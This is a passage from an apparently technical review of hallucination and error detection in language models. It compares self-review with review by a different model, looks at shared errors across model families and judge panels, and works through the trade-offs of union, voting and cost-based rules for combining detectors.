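| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The two small models detected errors slightly less well than the model that wrote the text, but adding either one to it improved detection. Choosing a model from a different family raised the combined score by about 0.01 at both sizes, while choosing a much larger model raised it by about 0.033, roughly three times as much. These differences are small and come from text by one model on one set of questions.

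A check can also be improved without changing the model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, but corrected the same errors when a user supplied them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the open models tested, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, so presenting the text as someone else's might be enough to make them do it.

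*VeriHarness* (2026) gives further reasons why a second check by the same model can help. The checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source, or compare drafts that disagree. A fair test of a different model as the checker should therefore also have the original model check its own text in a fresh session.

### Song's review experiment

In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the logs, Opus then planted five errors of different types in each text, including a false fact, a contradiction and a missing function.

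Opus was the reviewer in four of the ten conditions. In one of these, it saw only the finished text in a fresh session, a method from Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026). The other six conditions used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Each condition had three runs on all 30 texts, making 900 sessions in total. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and one 30-session run whose records were of uncertain origin.

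The main comparison gave each option two reviews, all without the original request:

| Reviews | Texts compared | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Opus twice | All 30 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | All 30 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 29 without a failed session | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | The same 29 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair beat two Opus reviews by 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22). It beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4.1 points (interval −2.1 to 10.3), which was not statistically significant.

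GPT-5.4 seems to have been the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. Switching from two Opus reviews to two GPT-5.4 reviews would gain about 10 points, and then replacing one GPT-5.4 review with an Opus review would gain another 4. For someone who can choose either model, the gain from mixing them is only those 4 points, which may be due to chance.

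Some evidence still suggests that the difference between the models helped. If only ability mattered, we would expect a mixed pair to score about halfway between the two same-model pairs, at roughly 47.5%, but it scored 9 points higher. Luck may explain part of this, because the mixed pair used Opus's best run. However, every mixed pair Song formed from the three runs beat every pair of Opus runs. The mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for the Opus pairs.

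The overlap in catches supports the same conclusion. Two runs of the same reviewer under the same conditions shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either caught, while Opus and an outside model shared 37% to 46%. When Opus reviewed the text in a fresh session without the request, the overlap with its reviews in the original conversation was 60%, so the change made little difference to which errors it found. But differences in recall can also lower the overlap. Opus and the outside model shared 85 errors, compared with about 96 expected if their catches had been unrelated.

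On code, Opus in a fresh session had the highest F1, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 at its best. Opus led because of its precision. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher recall, at 40.0% against 36.7%, so it could still be useful as a second reviewer of code. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Opus conditions, with F1 scores of 30.1% to 42.1% against 17.4% to 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

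Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, had an F1 of 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it. A fresh Opus session had 28.6%, so Flash showed no advantage over it. A reviewer with a low F1 can still catch errors that others miss, but a smaller test on news fact-checking suggests that Flash caught few of these. Over three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 33 of 43 errors and Opus found 24. Together they found 37, and adding Flash's three runs brought the total to 38.

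Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. A keyword search placed 187 of their 1,995 findings that matched no planted error in this category. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool specific to the generator did not exist. Some of the other unmatched findings may be real errors, because the scoring credited only planted ones.

Another weakness is that the automatic matcher could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying what was wrong there, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The reviewers also had different system instructions, and there was only one generator, so the experiment can't separate a reviewer's ability from its independence from the generator.

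The comparison also doesn't test whether a different model avoids the author's own factual mistakes. Opus planted the errors on purpose and recorded the correct answers, so the false facts were presumably not mistakes it would make itself. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus was larger on contradictions (53% against 37%) than on false facts (58% against 48%). The reviewers may simply have noticed different things.

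Song also reanalysed an older test in which GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B looked for errors in their own answers, and used Claude 3 Opus as the outside model. Combining one review by the model that wrote the answer with one by Claude found only 0.5 points more of the errors than two reviews by the model that wrote it, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Adding Claude raised both recall and false alarms on GPT-4's answers and lowered both on Llama's, so it may mainly have changed how readily the pair flagged answers.

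### Outside models that read hidden states

In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 read RAGTruth answers written by the larger Mistral-7B. Each classifier used hidden states from one of the two models to find the first token of every hallucinated span.

The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.005, because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination.

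| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Reads the sequence in both directions (BiLSTM) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with a layer that discourages impossible label sequences (CRF) | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and a CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, a pretrained text encoder, with a CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2 had the best score overall, at 0.242 against Mistral's best of 0.221. SmolLM2 is the smaller model, so its size can't explain the lead. But Mistral's own states worked better with the two simplest classifiers, and the comparison is based on 57 tokens and one random seed.

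Other experimental choices could easily produce a gap of 0.021. When Gupta and Buscaldi detected errors in SmolLM2's own text, replacing the layers they had selected with random ones raised one classifier's score from 0.330 to 0.380. They also ran Mistral at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have weakened the signal in its internal states.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested how well seven small models detect hallucinations in RAGTruth answers that other models wrote. The seven ranged from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, yet their best AUROCs were all between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 0.825, and a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 8 billion.

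A small reader can be almost as useful as one 18 times its size, at least after training on thousands of labelled answers. The gap may look smaller than it is, because every classifier also received the same separate hallucination detector's score and measures of answer length and word overlap. But most of the useful information seems to have come from the readers' attention patterns.

The study doesn't show that outside readers detect errors better than the model that wrote the text, because none of the seven readers wrote any of it. Singh and colleagues compare their results with a published score of 0.73 for ReDeEP, a method that uses the generator's own internal states, but ReDeEP also uses different features and a different classifier. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) point out in *Grounding Probes* that ReDeEP's published figures cover only text from Llama models, so they aren't comparable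 with results from all six RAGTruth generators. Singh and colleagues' breakdown by generator doesn't answer the question either, because their processed data had lost the generator labels and they used artificial groups instead.

In tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, how they used a model mattered more than which model they chose. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of four outside models had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894. When the researchers asked the same models whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROCs were only 0.418 to 0.728. The classifiers had the advantage of training on 15,090 labelled responses, but the result shows that a model that detects errors poorly when prompted can still supply useful information to a detector.

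*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests the effect of authorship more directly, using five models as both generators and detectors. Scores on another model's text were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on a model's own text. Larger detectors did better whichever model had written the text. Authorship therefore seems to matter little for this kind of detector.

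The model that wrote a text may have information that another model lacks. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model of similar size. Across all questions, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, predictions from the model's own states were about 5% better, but they were no better in mathematics.

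That test may favour the model that wrote the text. If an outside model's states partly reflect whether it can answer the question correctly itself, they will mislead a detector on questions where only one of the two models is right. Still, the result is some reason to combine the writing model's states with an outside model's, as Tan and colleagues did, rather than replace them.

### When each model scores only its own answers

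*Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (Dey, Merugu and Kaveri, 2025) offers apparently strong evidence that one model can detect errors in another's text. The paper compared five models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted how often one model in each pair detected a hallucination that the other missed. The results ranged from 8.6% to 33.2% of examples. Llama-2-13B detected hallucinations that Alpaca-7B missed on 28.2% of examples, and the reverse happened on 21%.

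But each model answered the questions itself, and the detection method scored only that model's answer. An incorrect answer counted as detected if its uncertainty score was above 0.5. Suppose Alpaca gives one wrong answer with low uncertainty, while Llama gives a different wrong answer with high uncertainty. In the table, this counts as a hallucination that Llama detected and Alpaca missed, although Llama was never given Alpaca's answer and might have accepted it.

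The figures therefore show that the models are uncertain about different questions. That helps in choosing which model's answer to use, which is the purpose of the method Dey and colleagues propose. But the figures aren't evidence that one model can catch another's errors. A suitable test would have all five models score the same set of answers.

### A different model or a better one?

When models check each other's answers, a model's ability often matters more than whether it wrote the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to judge both models' answers to exam questions. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Qwen also answered more of the exam questions correctly, scoring 83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%.

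Xiao and colleagues then asked each model to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. Qwen's extra knowledge helped less here, and the two models did about equally well. Neither had a clear advantage in predicting its own performance. But both had trained on thousands of labelled examples, which may have removed a bias that models without this training have towards their own answers.

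Stronger models also tend to make errors that are harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini and GPT-5 both found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so Gemini's trouble with its own solutions may be due to subtler errors rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes. All three models most easily caught errors by Claude, the weakest of the three.

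*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a larger comparison, has the same problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured "verifier gain", the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepted minus the share among all answers. Gains were generally largest when the verifier came from a different family than the model it checked, and smallest when a model checked its own work. Gains also fell as the two models' answers became more alike.

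This pattern may partly reflect how much room each model's answers left for improvement. If a strong model answers 90% of questions correctly, checking its own answers can raise accuracy by at most 10 points, while checking a weaker model that is right 40% of the time could raise that model's accuracy by up to 60. Lu and colleagues also suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

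A factorial design can separate these effects by having every model check text from every model, including itself. Here is an invented example with a stronger checker, A, and a weaker one, B. The figures show what share of real errors each catches:

| Checker | Errors written by A | Errors written by B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 75% |
| **B** | 45% | 50% |

An experiment that used only B's text would show A, the outside model, catching 25 percentage points more of the errors than B. One that used only A's text would show B, now the outside model, catching 5 points fewer than A. In the full table, A catches an average of 62.5% of errors across both texts and B catches 47.5%, so A's greater ability adds 15 points. The models catch an average of 60% of each other's errors and 50% of their own, so checking another model's text adds 10 points. A has both advantages on B's text, which gives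 it the 25-point lead. On A's text, B gains 10 points from being the outside model but still trails by 5 because A's ability advantage is 15.

Song's experiment has only one column of this table, because Opus wrote all the texts. Two models wouldn't be quite enough either, since A might be good at catching the kind of error B makes. With several models, we can estimate each one's ability as a checker, how hard its errors are to catch, and the additional effect of checking its own text.

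*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design on questions about medical images. Six open models judged 20,394 wrong answers written by the same six models, without being told which model wrote each one. After allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each author's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher for all six models when the error was their own. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

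This seems to happen partly because the models repeat their mistakes. Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their first answer, and for 79% of the wrong answers, the second answer was the same as the first or compatible with it. Having the same model start over would therefore have removed few of these errors.

But the models were also more likely to accept their own correct answers. In a second test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, they accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. So switching to an outside checker would catch more errors, but it would also reject more correct answers, much like lowering a detector's threshold.

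The remaining 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12) are better evidence of a blind spot for errors. This figure varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma 4 to −7 for Phi-4-Multimodal, which favoured its own correct answers more than its own wrong ones. These were small models tested on medical images, and stronger models checking text may behave differently.

The same design could show whether a mixed pair of detectors is worth running. Two models, A and B, would each review every text twice, so that we could compare two reviews by A, two by B, and one by each. The texts would come from A, B and a third model, C. They would include correct passages as well as natural errors, so that the pairs could be compared at equal false-alarm rates. If the mixed pair beats both same-model pairs on C's text, A and B must detect different errors regardless of which model wrote the text. If it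 does better only on text by A or B, the benefit probably comes from having a checker that didn't write the text.

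## Errors that different model families share

Models share many errors even when they come from different model families, which are groups of related models that usually have the same developer. People often choose a second detector from another family in the hope that it will make different errors.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models on Helm both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which is lower because most of the questions have ten options. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the two results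 are similar, at 0.40 and 0.34.

Sharing a developer had only a modest effect on how often two models agreed. On Helm, models from the same developer agreed about 2 points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, and two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and high accuracy added 5. Pairs that shared neither a developer nor a base architecture still agreed about 40% of the time.

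Two models can also be similar even if they come from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will seem to share an error, and this will happen most often to the most accurate models.

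Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method counted wrong answers as correct if they matched the grading model's own. It therefore inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same developer.

### A panel of nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one short text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking a claim against a source. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

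Kohli asked how many independent votes would be worth as much as the panel's nine. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance, a measure of random variation, by *k*. If the judges' errors are correlated, the variance falls less. With an average correlation (phi) between pairs of judges,

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average phi).

The average correlation (phi) between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

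The results were similar on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, the main task | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, the same task on other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, choosing the better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

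On the main task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. A unanimous verdict was much more reliable than a typical one, but it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average phi was 0.389 for judges from different families and about 0.436 for judges from the same one, though the panel had only two same-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest phi, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven from this panel. Kohli thinks this is because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

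Asking the judges to reason before answering didn't help either. It raised the average phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### What the panel result means for detectors

Many of the shared errors were on items where people also disagreed. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the test with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people chose the same "wrong" answer as the panel. Some of these items may have more than one reasonable answer.

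Contested labels don't explain most of the correlation, though. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Some items may be hard for models but easy for people, and this comparison can't separate that from other causes of shared error.

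The effective number also counts misses and false alarms alike. For a hallucination detector that should flag both contradicted and unsupported claims, the 51 shared errors look quite different:

| Correct label | Panel's answer | Items | Result for a hallucination detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Contradicted or neither | 23 | All nine raise a false alarm |
| Neither | Contradicted | 14 | Most or all correctly flag the claim |
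| Contradicted | Neither | 7 | Most or all correctly flag the claim |
| Other combinations | | 7 | All nine may miss the hallucination |

The nine judges would therefore have shared at most 7 misses among the 524 contradicted or unsupported claims (1.3%). They would have shared 23 false flags among the 476 supported claims (4.8%). The panel's most common shared error was being too strict about what a text supports. The 5.1% figure isn't a rate of shared misses, though the judges might behave differently if asked only whether to flag a claim.

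Even when the effective number of judges is low, a second judge can still catch errors the first one missed. At the panel's average error rate and correlation, one judge would be right on about 41% of the items another got wrong. The figure varies a lot between pairs. Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but the phi correlation between their errors was only 0.161, which implies that Scout was right on about 56% of the items Gemini got wrong. Gemini was right on only about 26% of the items Claude got wrong.

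A group of detectors with a low effective number of votes can still include a useful one. As an extreme example, suppose eight detectors are identical and a ninth has a recall of 50% and misses errors independently of them. The effective number of votes is only 1.25, and the other eight would always outvote the ninth. Yet the ninth would catch half of the hallucinations that the others missed.

### Separating individual and shared error

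Gorbett and colleagues measured shared misses by counting how often two models accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 open models from five families on five datasets, using classifiers applied to each model's hidden states. They then split the shared misses into the number expected from the two error rates alone and the number added by correlation.

The table gives these as percentages of all false claims, for the three families with more than one model. To separate true claims from false ones, the mass-mean classifier uses the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, and the logistic classifier uses logistic regression.

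| Classifier and pair | Expected from individual error rates | Added by correlation | Total shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Mass-mean, different families | 5.1 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Logistic, same family | 3.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Logistic, different families | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8.4 |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but lowered total shared misses by at most one percentage point. With the mass-mean classifier, that reduction was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Which two models were paired mattered much more, with shared misses ranging from 0.5% to 29%.

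Improving accuracy had a larger effect. When both methods accepted claims at the same rate, shared misses were 13.3% with the models' own yes-or-no answers and 9.1% with the mass-mean classifiers. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower individual error rates, since the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 points.

A second classifier still helped, rejecting on average about two-fifths of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted. But each model judged short, fixed claims, and the classifiers had trained on labelled examples, so the figure may differ for prompted detectors reading long answers.

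### How overlap depends on the task

Liu and colleagues found that the overlap between two judges' errors depended heavily on the type of hallucination. For Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol, the Jaccard overlap of errors was 0.13 on source conflicts and 0.50 on logical contradictions.

The figure for source conflicts, which come from RAGTruth, is low mostly because Decider tends to miss hallucinations while Sol tends to raise false alarms, as described earlier. The same response can't be both a miss and a false alarm.

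The published error rates allow a fairer comparison. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages:

| | Source conflicts | Logical contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decider's misses and false alarms | 297 and 55 | 254 and 69 |
| Sol's misses and false alarms | 56 and 499 | 195 and 104 |
| Jaccard overlap of errors | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Highest overlap possible with these counts | 0.14 | 0.72 |
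| Sol's misses that Decider caught | at most 11 of 56 (20%) | at most 57 of 195 (29%) |
| Decider's misses that Sol caught | at least 241 of 297 (81%) | at most 116 of 254 (46%) |

On source conflicts, Decider therefore adds little to Sol. Adding Sol to Decider would catch many more errors, but it would also bring in most of Sol's 499 false alarms.

The judges shared many more misses on logical contradictions. Sol also missed at least 138 of the 254 contradictions that Decider missed. Some of this overlap may be because all the judges did poorly on the same material. The balanced accuracies of Decider, Jev, Luna and Sol, where 50% is chance, ranged from 48% to 68% on reasoning chains without arithmetic and from 67% to 84% on chains with it.

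### When at least one model is right

Some studies estimate what a group of models could achieve by counting the questions that at least one of them gets right. The result is often called oracle accuracy, because reaching it would require an oracle that always knew which model to trust.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that shared errors keep a vote from recovering it.

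However, the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of the models' knowledge. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions. The problem is worse with detectors, which give only two verdicts. If one flags everything and another flags nothing, one of them is always right, but together they provide no information about which text is hallucinated.

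The hardest questions were also partly at fault. Five of them got no correct answer from any model. One of these depended on a document the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal experts disagree. So when every model fails a question, the cause may be the question rather than an error the models share.

The paper also found that models of similar ability tended to choose the same answers, regardless of developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for example, were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison includes correct answers, which accurate models tend to share.

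### Errors that every detector misses

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more detectors, knowing how much each pair overlaps is not enough to work out how many errors they all miss.

Suppose three detectors check text with 100 hallucinations. Each misses 30 of them, and every pair of detectors shares 10 misses. These facts fit both of the following cases:

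| Hallucinations missed by | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 60 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 |

In case A, each pair shares a different set of 10 misses, so every hallucination is caught by at least one detector. In case B, all the pairs share the same 10 misses, and no detector catches them. Each detector's recall and each pair's correlation are the same in both cases, but union recall is 100% in case A and 90% in case B.

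A group of detectors may also have a limit that adding more can't overcome. Suppose every detector misses a fraction *π* of hallucinations, perhaps because they repeat a common misconception. Each detector also misses a fraction *α* of the rest, independently of the others. The share that all *m* detectors miss is then

*π* + (1 − *π*) × *α*ᵐ.

If *π* is 5% and *α* is 20%, one detector misses 24% of hallucinations. Two detectors both miss 8.8%, and three all miss 5.8%. Adding seven more would lower the shared miss rate by less than one percentage point, because it cannot fall below 5%.

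Chen found signs of such a limit in tests of 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlation of every pair predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. A simpler version using a single average correlation was accurate for pairs but underestimated joint failure by more as the group grew. Some of the 17 problems may have been faulty, as in the Colombian law test, but faulty problems would also limit the gain from adding models.

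Question format can hide failures that models share. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and for each question at least one model chose the right answer. When the same questions came without options, all the models failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the difference. They could also make a group of yes-or-no detectors seem able to identify more errors than it can, since some may flag a hallucinated response without recognising what is wrong with it.

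The most reliable way to measure shared errors is to count the labelled hallucinations that every detector missed. Even a count of zero doesn't rule them out. In a multiple-choice test of 52 models, at least one model answered each of the 130 science questions correctly, but the true rate at which all the models fail on the same question could still have been as high as 3%.

### Choosing models for diversity

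Labelled errors are expensive to collect, so it would help to be able to predict which models will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Their method is based on file compression. Two answers with similar phrasing and structure take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones of the same length. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

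(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) ÷ the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*).

The researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling each answer's contents, then removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled versions. The remainder measures how differently the answers were organised, apart from differences in length and mix of characters.

Models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. With two better measures of that similarity, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11.

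They then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and tested the 200 most diverse. In these groups, a majority agreed on a wrong answer for 11.4 of every 100 questions and on the correct answer for 72.4, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 in groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups had only about 0.4 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong, which suggests that choosing for diversity would help less when a group flags every answer that at least one member flags.

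Tieman and Markou suspect that the models had little useful diversity because their developers use similar data and methods, and may train some models on others' output. Their method could still help narrow a long list of possible second detectors when no labelled errors are available. But they tested exam-style answers rather than hallucination detection, so any candidate needs testing on labelled hallucinations.

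## Rules for combining detectors

Two detectors that miss different errors are only useful together if the rule for combining them keeps the right flags. Suppose detector A misses an error that detector B would catch. The outcome depends on the rule:

| Rule | What happens to the error that A misses and B catches | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Union | B's flag stands | Both detectors on every item |
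| Majority vote | B's flag stands only if a third detector agrees | Three detectors on every item |
| Arbitration | A third judge decides | Two detectors, plus the judge when they disagree |
| Cascade, with A first | B checks the item only if A was unsure | A on every item, B on some |
| Trained combiner | The result depends on how much weight B's flags earned on labelled examples | Every detector on every item |

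### Union and its break-even point

The union rule flags whatever either detector flags. It can't lower recall, but it keeps both detectors' false alarms.

In the earlier example, A caught 150 of 200 hallucinated spans and B caught 15 that A missed. Suppose A raises 40 false alarms, and B repeats 10 of those and adds 60 of its own. Then only 15 of the 75 flags that B adds are correct, a precision of 20%.

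| | A alone | Union of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 150 | 165 |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Recall | 75% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 79% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

To find out how precise the extra flags must be, it helps to write F1 in counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all hallucinations).

For A alone, that is 300 ÷ 390. If B adds *n* flags and *t* of them are correct, the top of the fraction grows by 2*t* and the bottom by *n*. The fraction rises only if 2*t* ÷ *n* is larger than the F1 we started with, so

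precision of the extra flags (*t* ÷ *n*) must exceed F1 ÷ 2.

Adding B's extra flags raises F1 here only if more than 38.5% of them are correct, and the actual share is well below that. With its 15 unique catches, B could add at most 23 false alarms and still raise F1. This break-even share is higher when A is better, but it never exceeds 50%.

B has 110 correct flags and 70 false alarms, an overall precision of 61%. That figure would be a poor guide to what B adds to A, because most of B's correct flags repeat A's.

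The same test shows which flags are worth removing. The flags that only A raised include 55 real errors and 30 false alarms, so they are 65% precise. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove all of them and lower F1 to 0.62.

Balanced accuracy has a different break-even point. Extra flags raise it if their precision exceeds the share of all items that are hallucinated, which is the precision random flagging would achieve. When hallucinations are rare, extra flags can therefore raise balanced accuracy even with very low precision.

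On RAGTruth, for example, Decider's F1 was about 0.79, so extra flags would lower it unless their precision was at least 39%. Based on the error rates and overlap that Liu and colleagues published, adding Sol's flags would catch about 245 more hallucinated responses and raise about 450 more false alarms, a precision of about 35%. F1 would therefore fall slightly, to about 0.76. Balanced accuracy would hardly change, because that precision is about equal to the share of responses that contained a hallucination.

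### A break-even based on costs

F1 has no information about what an error costs. Let *C*miss be the cost of letting a hallucination through and *C*false the cost of a false alarm. If a group of flags has precision *p*, each flag saves *p* × *C*miss on average and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*false. The flags are worth keeping if

*p* > *C*false ÷ (*C*false + *C*miss).

B's extra flags, 20% of which are correct, are worth keeping if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. In a medical setting, it may be a hundred times as bad. The F1 break-even of 38.5% corresponds to a ratio of 1.6, which depends only on A's score and may be unrelated to the user's situation.

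If a person checks every flag, correct flags take time too. At four minutes each, checking B's 75 extra flags would take five hours and reveal 15 errors, or 20 minutes per error. The user can add the cost of running B and compare the total with the damage an average error would do.

Song's mixed pair of reviewers was a union of this kind. Song's main comparison counted only the planted errors found. To decide whether the mixed pair was worth running, a user would also need to know how many extra false alarms it raised.

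### Majority voting

In a majority vote among three detectors, an error is flagged only if at least two of them catch it. The 15 errors that B catches and A misses are therefore flagged only when a third detector, C, also catches them. The same applies to the 55 errors that A catches and B misses, so adding two weaker detectors to A can lower recall as well as raise it.

The vote differs from A's verdict only when B and C both disagree with A. It helps when A is wrong and the other two are right, and it hurts when A is right and the other two are wrong. If the three make errors independently, voting beats A alone only if

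odds of B × odds of C > odds of A,

where a detector's odds are its accuracy divided by its error rate. If A is right 80% of the time, its odds are 4. Two partners with 65% accuracy have odds of about 1.86 each, which multiply to 3.4, so the vote would be right only 78.7% of the time. With 70% accuracy each, they would raise it to 82.6%.

Real detectors' errors are correlated, so B and C are less likely to be right on the items that A gets wrong. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Together, they barely beat the best single judge on one task and did worse than it on the other three.

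Ren and colleagues tried three voting panels on AuthenHallu, their set of 800 responses from real conversations. These counts come from the published precision and recall:

| Model or panel | Caught, of 251 | False alarms, of 549 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 162 | 94 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 181 | 155 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123 | 103 | 51.6 |
| Panel of those three | 165 | 110 | 62.7 |
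| Panel of Gemma, Qwen-3 and Qwen-2.5-7B | 160 | 112 | 61.2 |
| Panel of all four, plus Llama-3.3-70B | 145 | 96 | 58.9 |

No panel beat the best single model on precision, recall or F1. The five-model panel did worst. Three of its members had a recall below 50%, and those three could outvote Gemma and Qwen-3 together.

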